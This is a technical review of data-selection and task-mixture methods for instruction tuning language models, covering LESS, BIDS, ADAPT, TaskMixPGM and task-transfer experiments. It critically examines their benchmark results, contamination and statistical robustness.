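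Some benchmarks still dominated the selection, because their influence scores were higher across the whole pool. When LESS selected 10 percent of the data, about 9,300 of the 28,900 chosen examples had their greatest average influence on MMLU, and only 280 on IFEval. Yet the model scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 after training on random data. BBH dropped from 65.0 to 62.0, while IFEval rose from 17.8 to 19.3. High influence scores for a benchmark evidently didn't mean that its score could rise much.

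On average across all seven benchmarks, LESS scored half a point higher than random selection with 5 percent of the data and half a point lower with 10 or 15 percent.

Dai and colleagues proposed a correction called BIDS. It first rescales the influence scores for each query example to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then builds the training set one example at a time. Let $A_{ij}$ be the rescaled influence of candidate $i$ on query example $j$, and let $T$ be the set chosen so far. BIDS adds the candidate with the largest value of

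$$\max_j \Big( A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k \in T} A_{kj} \Big).$$

The method looks for the candidate whose influence on some query example most exceeds the current set's average influence on that example. If the current set does little for IFEval, a candidate that helps with IFEval will stand out.

BIDS averaged 44.6, 46.0 and 46.1 with 5, 10 and 15 percent of the data, compared with 43.4, 44.9 and 45.7 for random selection. Its advantage shrank to 0.4 points at 15 percent, where random selection averaged slightly higher on the six benchmarks other than IFEval.

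The subset's small lead over the full pool also depends on IFEval. Four passes over the 15 percent subset gave an average score of 47.1, compared with 46.9 for one pass over the full pool. On IFEval, training on the subset gave 23.4 and training on the full pool gave 17.5. Without IFEval, the full pool has the higher average, at 51.8 compared with 51.0 for the subset.

All seven benchmarks supplied query examples, so none was held out. But the experiment shows that fitting a mixture to several targets can lower the score on one of them, even when that benchmark was equally represented in the query set.

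### Choosing data for chat and testing other abilities

Ivison and colleagues also ran a test with query examples from outside the evaluation suite, so all seven benchmarks were held out. The examples came from Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

The table separates AlpacaEval from the average of the other six benchmarks, because AlpacaEval is also a chat test with a model as judge.

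| Training data | AlpacaEval, Tülu 2 pool | Other six, Tülu 2 pool | AlpacaEval, Tülu 3 pool | Other six, Tülu 3 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random sample | 43.2 | 48.2 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| RDS+, queries from all seven benchmarks | 45.6 | 51.8 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 59.4 | 48.9 | 84.5 | 64.5 |

With the Tülu 2 pool, selecting for Arena Hard gave an overall average of 50.4, close to the 50.9 from selecting for the seven benchmarks themselves. Ivison and colleagues concluded that a high-quality query set can produce a mixture that generalises to unseen tasks. The individual scores support a narrower conclusion, because much of the lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval. On the other six benchmarks, the average lead was only 0.7 points. GSM8K rose by 14 points, while four of the remaining five scores fell. The choice of query set also mattered, as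 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gave an overall average only 0.3 points above the balanced random sample.

Results were much worse with the Tülu 3 pool. Selecting for Arena Hard again gave the best AlpacaEval score, but the average on the other six benchmarks was more than ten points lower than with random selection. SQuAD dropped from 87.4 to 66.3 and TyDiQA from 68.8 to 49.4.

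Answer format may explain part of those two losses. Both benchmarks expect a short excerpt from the passage as the answer, and Ivison and colleagues had noticed in pilot experiments that models could lose marks on SQuAD for correct but wordy answers. Training on chat data could easily encourage wordiness. Format less obviously explains the drops of 5 points on MMLU and 9 on BBH. These results come from single training runs, but drops this large across several benchmarks are unlikely to be only noise.

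*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a more direct experiment. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples. Of these, 0, 30 or 70 percent came from Chatbot Arena and the rest from a mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and code data. On Arena Hard, the researchers recorded how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

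| Share of arena data | Arena Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, and the 26-point gain is far larger than the sampling error on 500 prompts. Some of the gain could come from contamination, because Chatbot Arena users often repeat prompts. The researchers found that 7.3 percent of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. If the training data overlapped with Arena Hard to a similar extent, repeated prompts could explain part of the gain but not most of it.

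*The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are highly specific. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because MMLU tests a different ability and the researchers didn't run a second chat benchmark.

The AlpacaEval results above partly fill this gap. Data chosen for Arena Hard also raised AlpacaEval scores with both pools, so the gain extended beyond one set of prompts. But both tests use a model as the judge, and the tuned models may have learned a style that such judges score highly.

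The evidence for harm to MMLU is also weak. The score fell by 2.1 points with 30 percent arena data but by only 0.6 with 70 percent. If arena data lowered the score, more of it should have lowered the score further. With one training run per mixture, the difference could be due to the random seed.

Results on two instruction-following tests may not agree either. Diddee and Ippolito examined this in their comparison of four general-purpose selection methods. One kept the longest responses, another kept the examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest, a third favoured examples that were difficult for a model, and a fourth selected for diversity. They applied all four to four datasets and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval and IFEval.

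With 1,000 training examples, IFEval and AlpacaEval scores were at best weakly related. With 10,000, models that did better on IFEval tended to do slightly worse on AlpacaEval. A developer who used either benchmark to choose a data-selection method could easily choose one that scored poorly on the other. IFEval checks whether answers meet explicit constraints, while AlpacaEval scores them by a judge's preference, so the two may measure different abilities even though both are described as tests of instruction following.

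Only the diversity-based method consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, and its advantage shrank as the budget grew. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on any subset, whether selected or random.

The four methods did pick useful examples, though. Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on random samples that excluded every example any of the methods had chosen, and these models did worst in most of their tests. The comparison shows why a gain on one instruction-following benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another, although it doesn't test targeted selection.

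## Experiments that learn task weights and test them on other benchmarks

Targeted selection compares individual training examples with a target benchmark. Some other methods learn a weight for each task without any benchmark data, and researchers then test the trained model on benchmarks. These experiments show how well a model can do on a benchmark when its training mixture wasn't fitted to that benchmark, a comparison that most studies of targeted selection lack. They can't show whether a mixture fitted to one benchmark also helps on others.

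### How ADAPT learns its weights

Kadasi and colleagues designed ADAPT to adjust the task weights while the model trains. It keeps one adjustable number $w_i$ for each of the $T$ tasks and turns these numbers into weights with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j}} .$$

This makes every weight positive and the total equal to 1. All the $w_i$ start at zero, so training begins with a uniform mixture.

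At each step, ADAPT draws a small batch of training examples from each task, computes the loss $\ell_i$ on each batch, and takes one training step on the weighted sum:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \sum_i p_i\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

It then measures the updated model's loss on a batch of validation examples from each task. These losses, $v_1, \dots, v_T$, go into a smooth version of the maximum:

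$$J = \tau \log \sum_i e^{v_i/\tau}.$$

Kadasi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3, so a task whose loss is 1 unit higher than another's has about 28 times as much influence on the next change to the weights. ADAPT therefore concentrates on the tasks with the highest loss.

Because the training step is differentiable, ADAPT can calculate how slightly different weights would have changed $J$. Raising the weight of task $i$ helps task $j$ when their gradients point the same way; LESS makes the same comparison between single examples. ADAPT then changes the $w_i$ to reduce $J - \lambda H(p)$, where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of the mixture. Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, so this term penalizes concentrating the weight on a few tasks.

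The validation examples come from the training tasks, so the calculation doesn't use GSM8K or any other benchmark. A high loss also doesn't mean that a task is useful. For example, one task type is writing titles, and even a very good model can't predict the exact title that someone chose.

Kadasi and colleagues compared ADAPT with uniform and size-proportional mixtures on 11 benchmarks, using three small models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B). The training data came from the 20 largest task types in Natural Instructions, a public collection of about 1,600 tasks. These types contain about 457 million tokens, and the training budgets were 1, 5 and 10 percent of that total, so even the largest was under 50 million tokens.

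### ADAPT's results by ability

One of the two fixed mixtures had the best average score in five of the nine combinations of model and budget, and ADAPT had the best in the other four. Most gaps were within 0.3 points. At the 10 percent budget, for example, the size-proportional mixture beat ADAPT by 16.31 to 16.18 on Gemma and by 16.46 to 16.40 on Llama, while ADAPT beat it by 21.78 to 21.66 on Qwen. No mixture made much difference, since the untuned models averaged 15.19, 15.16 and 20.92.

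Kadasi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Changing only the random seed moved the Tülu 3 average by much more than 0.3 points, though on a larger model and different tests. Gaps this small in single runs are therefore weak evidence for either side.

The differences from the uniform mixture varied by ability and model:

| Ability | Benchmarks | ADAPT compared with the uniform mixture |
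|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | MMLU-Pro, BBH | About 0.8 points higher for Gemma at 5%; higher for Llama; slightly lower for Qwen at 1%, then higher |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | Higher for Llama, especially at larger budgets |
| Reading comprehension and question answering | SQuADv2, DROP, TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions | About 0.45 points higher for Gemma at 5%; higher for Qwen at every budget; within about 1 point either way for Llama |
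| Code | HumanEval | About 3 points higher for Gemma at 5% and 10%; slightly higher for Qwen at 5%; lower for Llama at 1% |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Often 0.5 to 2 points higher for Llama and Qwen; slightly lower for Gemma at larger budgets |

The training data should help most with reading comprehension, since question answering supplies almost a quarter of the tokens in the pool. ADAPT's gains there were small but fairly consistent for Gemma and Qwen. Compared with the size-proportional mixture, it mostly scored higher at budgets of 1 and 5 percent and sometimes scored slightly lower at 10 percent.

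The four benchmarks in this group also test different things. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and DROP often requires arithmetic. Testers often give the factual questions in TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions without a passage, so these two benchmarks can measure memory more than reading. Kadasi and colleagues report the differences only as group averages, so an average gain of 0.45 points could mean a small gain on each benchmark, or 1.8 points on one and nothing on the others.

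The code results depend on very few of HumanEval's 164 problems. Gemma's 3-point gain comes from solving about five more problems. ADAPT leads the size-proportional mixture at 5 percent by three problems with Gemma (1.8 points) and two with Qwen (1.2 points).

Kadasi and colleagues also report that, with Gemma at 10 percent, ADAPT matched or beat the uniform mixture on 9 of 11 benchmarks and the size-proportional mixture on 7 of 11. These counts include ties in ADAPT's favor and ignore the size of each difference, which is how the size-proportional mixture could still have the higher average.

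### A mixture close to uniform

Kadasi and colleagues describe ADAPT as moving the budget towards harder, "benchmark-aligned tasks". One way to check how far the weights moved is the effective number of tasks:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The effective number equals $k$ when $k$ tasks share the budget equally. With three tasks weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squared weights sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The effective number is then 1/0.38, so the mixture is about as concentrated as an equal split among 2.63 tasks.

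For Gemma at the 1 percent budget, ADAPT's mixture had an effective number of tasks of 19.70 out of a possible 20. A mixture that gave half the tasks 5.6 percent each and the other half 4.4 percent each would have about the same effective number. No task could have received more than about 7.7 percent, compared with 5 percent in a uniform mixture.

The size-proportional mixture was much less even. Its effective number is about 7.7, based on the dataset sizes that Kadasi and colleagues list, because translation alone takes 30 percent of the examples. None of the 11 benchmarks tests translation, yet this mixture had the highest average for both Gemma and Llama at the 10 percent budget. At this scale, the average score seems to depend very little on how the budget is divided among these tasks.

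Even without the entropy term, the effective number of tasks for Gemma was 18.35. This is hard to reconcile with Kadasi and colleagues' description of several tasks as falling close to zero weight in that run, since the number could not exceed 18 with just two tasks at zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the entropy term could change the quantity ADAPT minimises by at most 0.003, yet this was enough to bring the weights back almost to uniform. Shifting weight between tasks therefore probably made little difference to the validation losses.

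Gemma's task weights therefore hardly changed at the 1 percent budget, so reallocation is unlikely to explain much of a change in benchmark scores there. Kadasi and colleagues report the effective number only for that setting, and the weights had more time to change at larger budgets. They base the claim partly on higher reasoning scores, but these don't prove that the model received more reasoning data. The pool also contains little that aligns with some benchmarks. None of its 20 task types is mathematics, and the closest to code is "program execution". A direct test would be to train a new model with ADAPT's final weights held fixed and compare it with one trained on the uniform mixture under otherwise identical settings.

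It is also not entirely clear what the weights control. In the algorithm as written, every task supplies a batch at every step, and the weights only scale the losses. Doubling a task's weight therefore doubles its effect on the update but not the number of tokens it supplies. However, the listed settings specify six tasks per step instead of 20, so the actual runs may have worked differently.

### Faster learning, measured in training tokens

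ADAPT looks much better on efficiency, matching the lowest validation loss of the fixed mixtures with between 4 and 38 percent of the budget. But the budget includes only training tokens, and ADAPT also processes a batch of validation examples for each task it trains on. If the two kinds of batch are the same size, counting both doubles the range to between 8 and 76 percent. Differentiating through the training step adds further computation.

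The runs also differed in how many examples they used per update. The fixed mixtures updated the model after every 8 batches of 8, or 64 examples. ADAPT updated after every 4 batches of 1, which comes to about 24 examples with six tasks per step, so it may have made more updates for the same number of tokens. The training procedure is a more plausible source of ADAPT's faster learning than the choice of tasks, because its mixture was nearly uniform in the one setting with a reported effective number of tasks.

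Kadasi and colleagues also tried nine combinations of learning rates for ADAPT and five learning rates for the fixed mixtures, and they don't say which scores they used to pick the best settings. If they used the benchmark averages, ADAPT had more chances to score well by luck.

Whatever caused it, the lower validation loss didn't produce higher benchmark averages.

### Weights from the relationships between tasks

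ADAPT learns its weights during training. Other methods fix the weights beforehand, based on how similar the tasks are. *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) represents each task by the average text embedding of its prompts. It uses no benchmark data. It adds tasks one at a time, choosing the one that contributes most beyond those already chosen, and gives more weight to tasks that contribute more.

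With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 25,000 examples, SMART averaged 39.8 across the tasks in MMLU and BBH, compared with 38.1 for a size-proportional mixture and 36.3 for a uniform one. The gain over the size-proportional mixture came from MMLU, which contributes 57 of the 80 tasks. On BBH, SMART scored lower than the size-proportional mixture, 30.1 to 31.7. With 100,000 examples, SMART led on both benchmarks.

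Two tasks with similar prompts may still teach a model different things. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* describes a method, TaskMixPGM, that compares how trained models behave instead. The researchers trained a separate adapter on each of 309 tasks, using Qwen2-7B, and tested every adapter on every task. Let $L_{ij}$ be the average log-probability that the model trained on task $i$ assigns to the correct answers for task $j$. The affinity between the two tasks is

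$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(L_{ij} - L_{jj}) + (L_{ji} - L_{ii})\big].$$

Suppose that on task A's answers, the model trained on A scores −1.0 and the model trained on B scores −1.2. On task B's answers, B's model scores −0.8 and A's model scores −1.4. The differences are −0.2 and −0.6, and the affinity is their average, −0.4. Most affinities are negative because a model usually does best on the task it trained on, and values near zero indicate closely related tasks. The average doesn't show that B's model does better on A than A's model does on B, so the affinity cannot represent help that runs mainly in one direction.

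TaskMixPGM then chooses the weights that maximise

$$\rho \sum_i d_i\, p_i \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, p_i p_j \;-\; \tfrac{\tau}{2}\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad d_i = \sum_j S_{ij}.$$

The $d_i$ term rewards tasks closely related to many others. The $S_{ij}$ term penalises giving weight to pairs of similar tasks, since the second adds little to the first. The $\tau$ term spreads the weight more evenly. Without it, the calculation put all the weight on one task, usually solving simple algebraic equations. This $\tau$ is a separate setting from ADAPT's temperature.

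The result depends heavily on $\rho$. As the researchers varied it, the number of tasks with any weight ranged from 302 to 6. They chose a value that kept 206 tasks, about two-thirds of the pool, and acknowledged that the affinities alone don't determine the right value.

At that setting, removing the penalty for redundancy moves only 3.5 percent of the weight. A simpler rule keeps the same number of tasks and weights them only by how closely they relate to the rest. Its mixture differs from the final one by about 1 percent. In practice, TaskMixPGM drops the least related third of the tasks and moderately favours the most closely related of those that remain.

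The balance between data sources barely changes. T0, a collection that rewrites the same datasets as many different prompts, supplies 62 percent of the tasks and receives 65 percent of the weight. The largest change is to SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, whose share falls from 5.5 percent in a uniform mixture to 0.6 percent. The mixture is still further from uniform than ADAPT's. Its effective size, which the researchers calculate as $e^{H(p)}$ instead of with the formula above, is 179.6 out of 309. The same formula gives ADAPT 19.9 out of 20.

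### Untargeted mixtures compared with LESS

The researchers used the same TaskMixPGM mixture to train three models, with budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 examples. They tested each model on BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, the hardest questions from MATH, and MuSR, which asks multi-step questions about long stories. LESS had an apparent advantage because it selected data and trained a separate model for each benchmark. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

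| Model and budget | Uniform | Size-proportional | SMART | LESS | TaskMixPGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, 25,000 | 36.96 | 36.88 | 37.88 | 35.53 | 39.17 |
| Qwen2-7B, 50,000 | 37.82 | 37.57 | 37.83 | 35.58 | 39.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, 25,000 | 26.08 | 26.45 | 26.72 | 26.44 | 27.93 |
| Llama-2-7B, 50,000 | 27.13 | 26.34 | 25.97 | 27.14 | 28.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25,000 | 36.74 | 36.96 | 32.07 | 44.98 | 48.17 |
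| Qwen3.5-9B, 50,000 | 41.15 | 41.31 | 32.22 | 46.07 | 51.66 |

TaskMixPGM beat LESS on all 36 individual scores. If the result holds up, one general mixture outperformed data selected specifically for each test. Computing the affinities for TaskMixPGM took about 128 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,280 for the gradients LESS uses.

LESS did, however, beat the uniform mixture on 22 of the 36 scores. It trailed on the other 14, including most of the GPQA scores. On Qwen3.5-9B it led by 8.2 points at the smaller budget and 4.9 at the larger. It also led on BBH in all six settings, by 5.6 and 6.5 points on Llama-2-7B. Its poor averages on Qwen2-7B come largely from MuSR, where it scored about 36 and the uniform mixture scored between 46 and 47. Without MuSR, its Qwen2-7B average would be slightly higher than the uniform mixture's at the smaller budget and slightly lower at the larger.

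Some of the losses may come from how the researchers ran LESS. They averaged the query gradients over a whole benchmark instead of within each subtask, and they took the highest-scoring examples overall, a rule that often did poorly in Nayak and colleagues' experiments. They may also have used fewer examples than their budget of 25,000. They describe filling it with the top 0.25 percent of the pool, but 0.25 percent of the 6.32 million examples they report is only about 15,800.

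They also tested each LESS model only on the benchmark it was built for, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the gains from LESS carry over to other benchmarks. It does suggest that targeting a benchmark can fail even on that benchmark, and that beating a uniform mixture isn't enough to justify the targeting.

The large differences on Qwen3.5-9B are especially hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro at the smaller budget, the uniform mixture scored 23.7, LESS 51.8 and TaskMixPGM 54.9. SMART scored 12.8, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Some mixtures probably disrupted how the model answers multiple-choice questions, since 25,000 ordinary training examples are unlikely to have erased most of a 9-billion-parameter model's knowledge. The comparison includes no scores for the untuned models, so the better mixtures may have improved the model or, as with Qwen3 in the experiments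 by Nayak and colleagues, only damaged it less.

### How secure the result is

Many of TaskMixPGM's leads are small. On Qwen2-7B at the smaller budget, it beat LESS by 0.29 points on BBH and 0.21 on MMLU-Pro, both less than the standard error of a single score. On Llama-2-7B at the same budget, it beat the uniform mixture in mathematics by 0.08 points, or one question out of 1,324. Still, TaskMixPGM beat LESS in all 36 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance even though scores from the same training run are not independent.

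The scores in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* are safer to treat as results of single runs, although the paper describes them as averages of three training runs with different seeds. The Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B scores match, to the last digit, those that Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* for an earlier version of the method, called TaskPGM. The main text of that paper mentions no repeated runs. The later paper also describes its error bars as the spread across three runs, but many are the size that sampling error alone would produce. For example, the standard formula for sampling error gives 0.36 points for a score of 18.77 percent on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, which is exactly the value listed.

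The two papers also give different values of $\rho$ for the same scores, 2 in the earlier paper and 0.02424 in the later one. According to the later paper, a value of 2 would leave only 6 tasks in the mixture. This discrepancy makes it harder to know which mixture produced the scores, but it doesn't invalidate them.

Chanda and colleagues also tried a second measure of affinity, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The choice of measure made a large difference. On Qwen2-7B with 50,000 examples, the mixture from the second measure scored 47.0 on IFEval, compared with 39.7 for the original. On Llama-2-7B with 25,000 examples, it scored 34.5 on BBH, compared with 41.0 for the original and 40.6 for LESS, so an untargeted mixture doesn't always beat targeted selection.

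The later paper tests only the original measure and calls the mixture "benchmark-independent". The calculation uses no benchmark data, but researchers had already seen how both measures scored on these six benchmarks, and those scores may have influenced the choice of method.

### Overlap between the task pool and the tests

A mixture can also benefit from test material that no one included on purpose. The researchers searched about 6 million examples in the pool for overlap with the six benchmarks and found no exact copies of test questions. They found shared runs of 13 tokens in less than 1 percent of the questions for five benchmarks, but in 20.8 percent of the MATH questions (275 of 1,324).

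A shared run of 13 tokens may be just a common phrase or formula, and the researchers did not determine how many of the 275 were real leaks. They list a paraphrase search among their methods but report results only for the exact and 13-token searches. The MATH scores are therefore weak evidence of learning. But they don't explain the overall ranking, because every method drew from the same pool, and on Qwen2-7B with 25,000 examples TaskMixPGM led the uniform mixture in mathematics by only 0.11 points.

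The more serious overlap is in the kinds of task. The pool includes worked solutions to GSM8K problems and several other mathematics sets. It also includes Lambert and colleagues' instruction-following data, which was written around IFEval's constraints and did not help with new ones. IFEval therefore influenced what went into the pool, even though it was not used to calculate the weights.

IFEval accounts for much of TaskMixPGM's advantage. On Qwen2-7B with 25,000 examples, TaskMixPGM beat the uniform mixture by 9.8 points on IFEval and by an average of 0.7 points on the other five benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-9B, it led the next-best method on IFEval by 10 to 12 points. A second instruction-following test with different constraints would show whether these gains extend beyond IFEval.

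Conversely, the pool contains reading-comprehension and programming data, but the six benchmarks test reading comprehension only indirectly and don't test code. Most of the tasks with the highest weights are reading-comprehension and question-answering prompts. SQuAD, DROP and TriviaQA could not serve as independent tests because the pool contains them. MuSR requires reading long passages, but it mainly tests reasoning about them.

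## Experiments that withhold a task and measure what helps it

The experiments on ADAPT and TaskMixPGM compared whole mixtures, so they don't show which training task raised or lowered a given score. Other researchers have left one task out of training, varied the remaining tasks, and recorded how the score on the omitted task changed. Barring contamination, any gain over the untuned model must come from training on the other tasks.

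### Early versions of the design

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) used ten reading-comprehension datasets. They trained BERT, a small language model of that period, on 75,000 questions from one of the larger datasets and tested it on that dataset and the others, counting only answers that matched the reference exactly. The model scored 78.0 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD, and between 23.3 and 60.4 after training on a different dataset. On average across all the datasets, training on the best substitute gave scores 31.5 percent lower than training on the dataset itself.

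One of their comparisons kept the questions the same and changed only the passages. TriviaQA's questions can come with Wikipedia pages or with snippets from a web search. When tested on snippets, a model scored 60.7 after training on snippets and 48.4 after training on Wikipedia text. Reading comprehension can therefore depend heavily on the kind of text.

Talmor and Berant also trained on a mixture of 15,000 questions from each of five datasets, which kept the total at 75,000. They tested this model on five other datasets. It came within 1.5 points of the best single source on four and beat it on the fifth. Since a developer can't know the best source without testing them all, an equal mixture was a sensible default.

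Work on instruction tuning made the test stricter by withholding whole types of task. Wei and colleagues found gains from adding task types to the training mixture, with no sign of levelling off at seven, the most they tried. They added the types in only one order, so they couldn't tell which training type had helped which withheld type.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model called T0. Its median score on each of the five withheld natural language inference datasets rose when they increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49, and rose again when they increased it to 55. They also found gains with a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas Wei and colleagues had found losses at 8 billion parameters and below. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their model's different pretraining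 and their more varied prompts could explain the disagreement.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, expanded the task collection that ADAPT later drew on. They trained on random samples from 757 English tasks and tested on 119 tasks of other types. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by roughly the same amount. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64, so the variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than the amount of data.

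### When one task beats many

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, questioned whether training on more tasks is better. They trained 296 "experts" from one 3-billion-parameter model, each on a single dataset with a single prompt, and compared them with the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which had trained on all the tasks together. On 11 datasets that neither the experts nor T0 had trained on, seven experts had a higher average score than T0. The best expert, trained to answer commonsense questions about short passages, averaged 54.6, compared with 51.4 for T0.

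The expert's average lead over T0 comes entirely from three datasets that require choosing the right ending for a sentence or story. T0 was ahead by about a point on the other eight. Prompt format may also have contributed to the expert's lead, because its training prompt contained no added instructions. Sanh and colleagues had found that removing the instructions from the prompts for one of those three datasets raised their larger T0's score from 33.7 to 57.9.

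Jang and colleagues also chose the best expert by its scores on the 11 datasets, which makes those datasets target benchmarks even though no expert trained on them. They then tested the same expert on 13 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied public collection. Its lead over T0 shrank from 3.2 points to 1.3, and it beat T0 on only six of the 13 tasks. Only a little of the advantage carried over to tasks that played no part in the choice.

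Choosing an expert for one ability could also reduce performance on another. The best expert on eight text-generation tasks was trained to summarise dialogues and beat T0 by 6.8 points on those tasks. On the original 11 datasets, which all require choosing among fixed answers, it scored 9.2 points below T0.

### Measuring the effect of each task

In all of these studies, each task came with its own texts, so a task could help because of the skill it required or because of its subject matter. Siboni and Rostami (2026) reduced this problem in *A Helps B While B Hurts A* by generating every task from the same 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. They used the 88 oldest papers for training examples and the 22 newest for test questions. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into eight types of task: fill-in-the-blank, two kinds of multiple choice, matching terms to definitions,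 writing definitions, explaining causes, answering multi-hop questions (which require combining two pieces of evidence), and criticising a study's methods.

The study consisted of 751 fine-tuning runs on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The developers had already instruction-tuned these models, so the experiment measured the effect of a further round. Nearly every run used 6,000 examples, none from the target task, divided equally among the task types in the mixture. Adding a task type therefore left fewer examples of each of the others.

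For the 32-billion-parameter model, 53 different mixtures excluded multi-hop questions. Siboni and Rostami used the results to estimate how much each of the other seven types helped or hurt. Let $y_T(M)$ be the accuracy on target $T$ after training on the set of task types $M$. Their model is

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S \ne T} \beta_{S\to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon,$$

where $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes task type $S$ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\beta_{S\to T}$ estimates how much including $S$ changes accuracy on $T$, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. For each target, they then subtract the average coefficient from all seven. The result estimates the change in accuracy when $S$ replaces an average task type. They call the full set of these numbers the transfer map.

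The table shows the entries that involve multi-hop questions for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points.

| Other task type | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | +1.27 | +0.50 |
| Term matching | +0.75 | +0.07 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | +0.29 |
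| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | +0.69 |
| Methodological critiques | −9.72 | −3.85 |

In the first row, replacing an average task type with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points. Replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. That coefficient was −1.9 before the average was subtracted, so adding multi-hop questions also made the model worse at definitions in absolute terms. Critiques caused the largest drop, lowering multi-hop accuracy by nearly 10 points relative to an average type.

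A symmetric measure, such as TaskMixPGM's affinities, would give the same value in both directions. For Qwen3-32B, the effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of task types, but they had clearly opposite signs in only three of those. For the Mistral model, the signs were clearly opposite in four pairs. More often, the tasks helped or hurt each other by unequal amounts, as with causal explanations and multi-hop questions.

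### Why the number of tasks explains little

The transfer map also affects how to read the earlier finding that more tasks help. Suppose that each task type has its own effect and that every additional type also brings a bonus $\gamma$, perhaps because variety is useful in itself. A mixture of $d$ types then gains $\sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma d$. But $d$ is simply the sum of the $z_S$. Adding a number $c$ to every task's effect and subtracting it from the bonus therefore changes the prediction by

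$$c \sum_S z_S - c\,d = 0 .$$

The two changes cancel for every mixture. For example, effects of +5, +1 and −3 for three tasks, with no bonus for variety, predict the same scores as effects of +4, 0 and −4 with a bonus of 1 point per task. So no amount of data on these mixtures could show which description is right.

Siboni and Rostami also prove that if a researcher plots accuracy against the number of tasks, the slope of the best-fitting line is a weighted average of the individual effects. A rising line therefore shows that the average added task helps, but not that every task does, so a developer could still do better by leaving some out.

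Wang and colleagues drew their training tasks at random, so their results are good evidence that a typical extra task helped across their tests. A developer who can't measure the effect of each task could reasonably add tasks on that basis. The results don't justify adding a particular task for a particular target, because some tasks contribute almost nothing, like the sentiment tasks in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

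In the Qwen3-32B runs, each additional task type was associated with a score 2.9 points higher on causal explanations but 0.8 points lower on definitions. Siboni and Rostami also tested how well they could predict the scores of mixtures left out of the fit. Knowing which task types a mixture contained explained 77 percent of the variation within each target, while knowing only how many it contained explained 11 percent. Allowing for interactions between pairs of types raised the 77 percent to 84 percent, so adding up the types' separate effects gives a good but incomplete approximation.

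The best number of tasks may also depend on the amount of training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, Jung and Jung (2026) compared 51 mixtures of programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Mixtures of one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, while some mixtures of three worked best with more data. Programming and mathematics helped each other, but programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

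Siboni and Rostami object that the same pattern would appear if the average effect of a task changed with the budget, so the pattern doesn't establish that having more tasks itself helps. Jung and Jung also tested on the five tasks they trained on, where dividing a small budget among more tasks leaves fewer examples for each. This is less of a concern when the test task is absent from training. Jung and Jung's result is still a reason not to assume that a mixture chosen with 6,000 examples would be the best one with 600,000.

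### Choosing a mixture and predicting the result

To choose a mixture for a target, Siboni and Rostami keep every task type whose coefficient is positive before subtracting the average. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, they keep definitions, causal explanations, fill-in-the-blank and term matching, and drop critiques and two kinds of multiple choice. The predicted gain over a uniform mixture of all seven types is the harm avoided by dropping those three. The coefficients behind the table put this gain at 10.35 points, with 9.89 from critiques and about 0.2 or 0.3 from each kind of multiple choice. Before the test runs, they recorded a prediction of 9.92 points, which differs because it came from a fit that also counted repeat runs separately.

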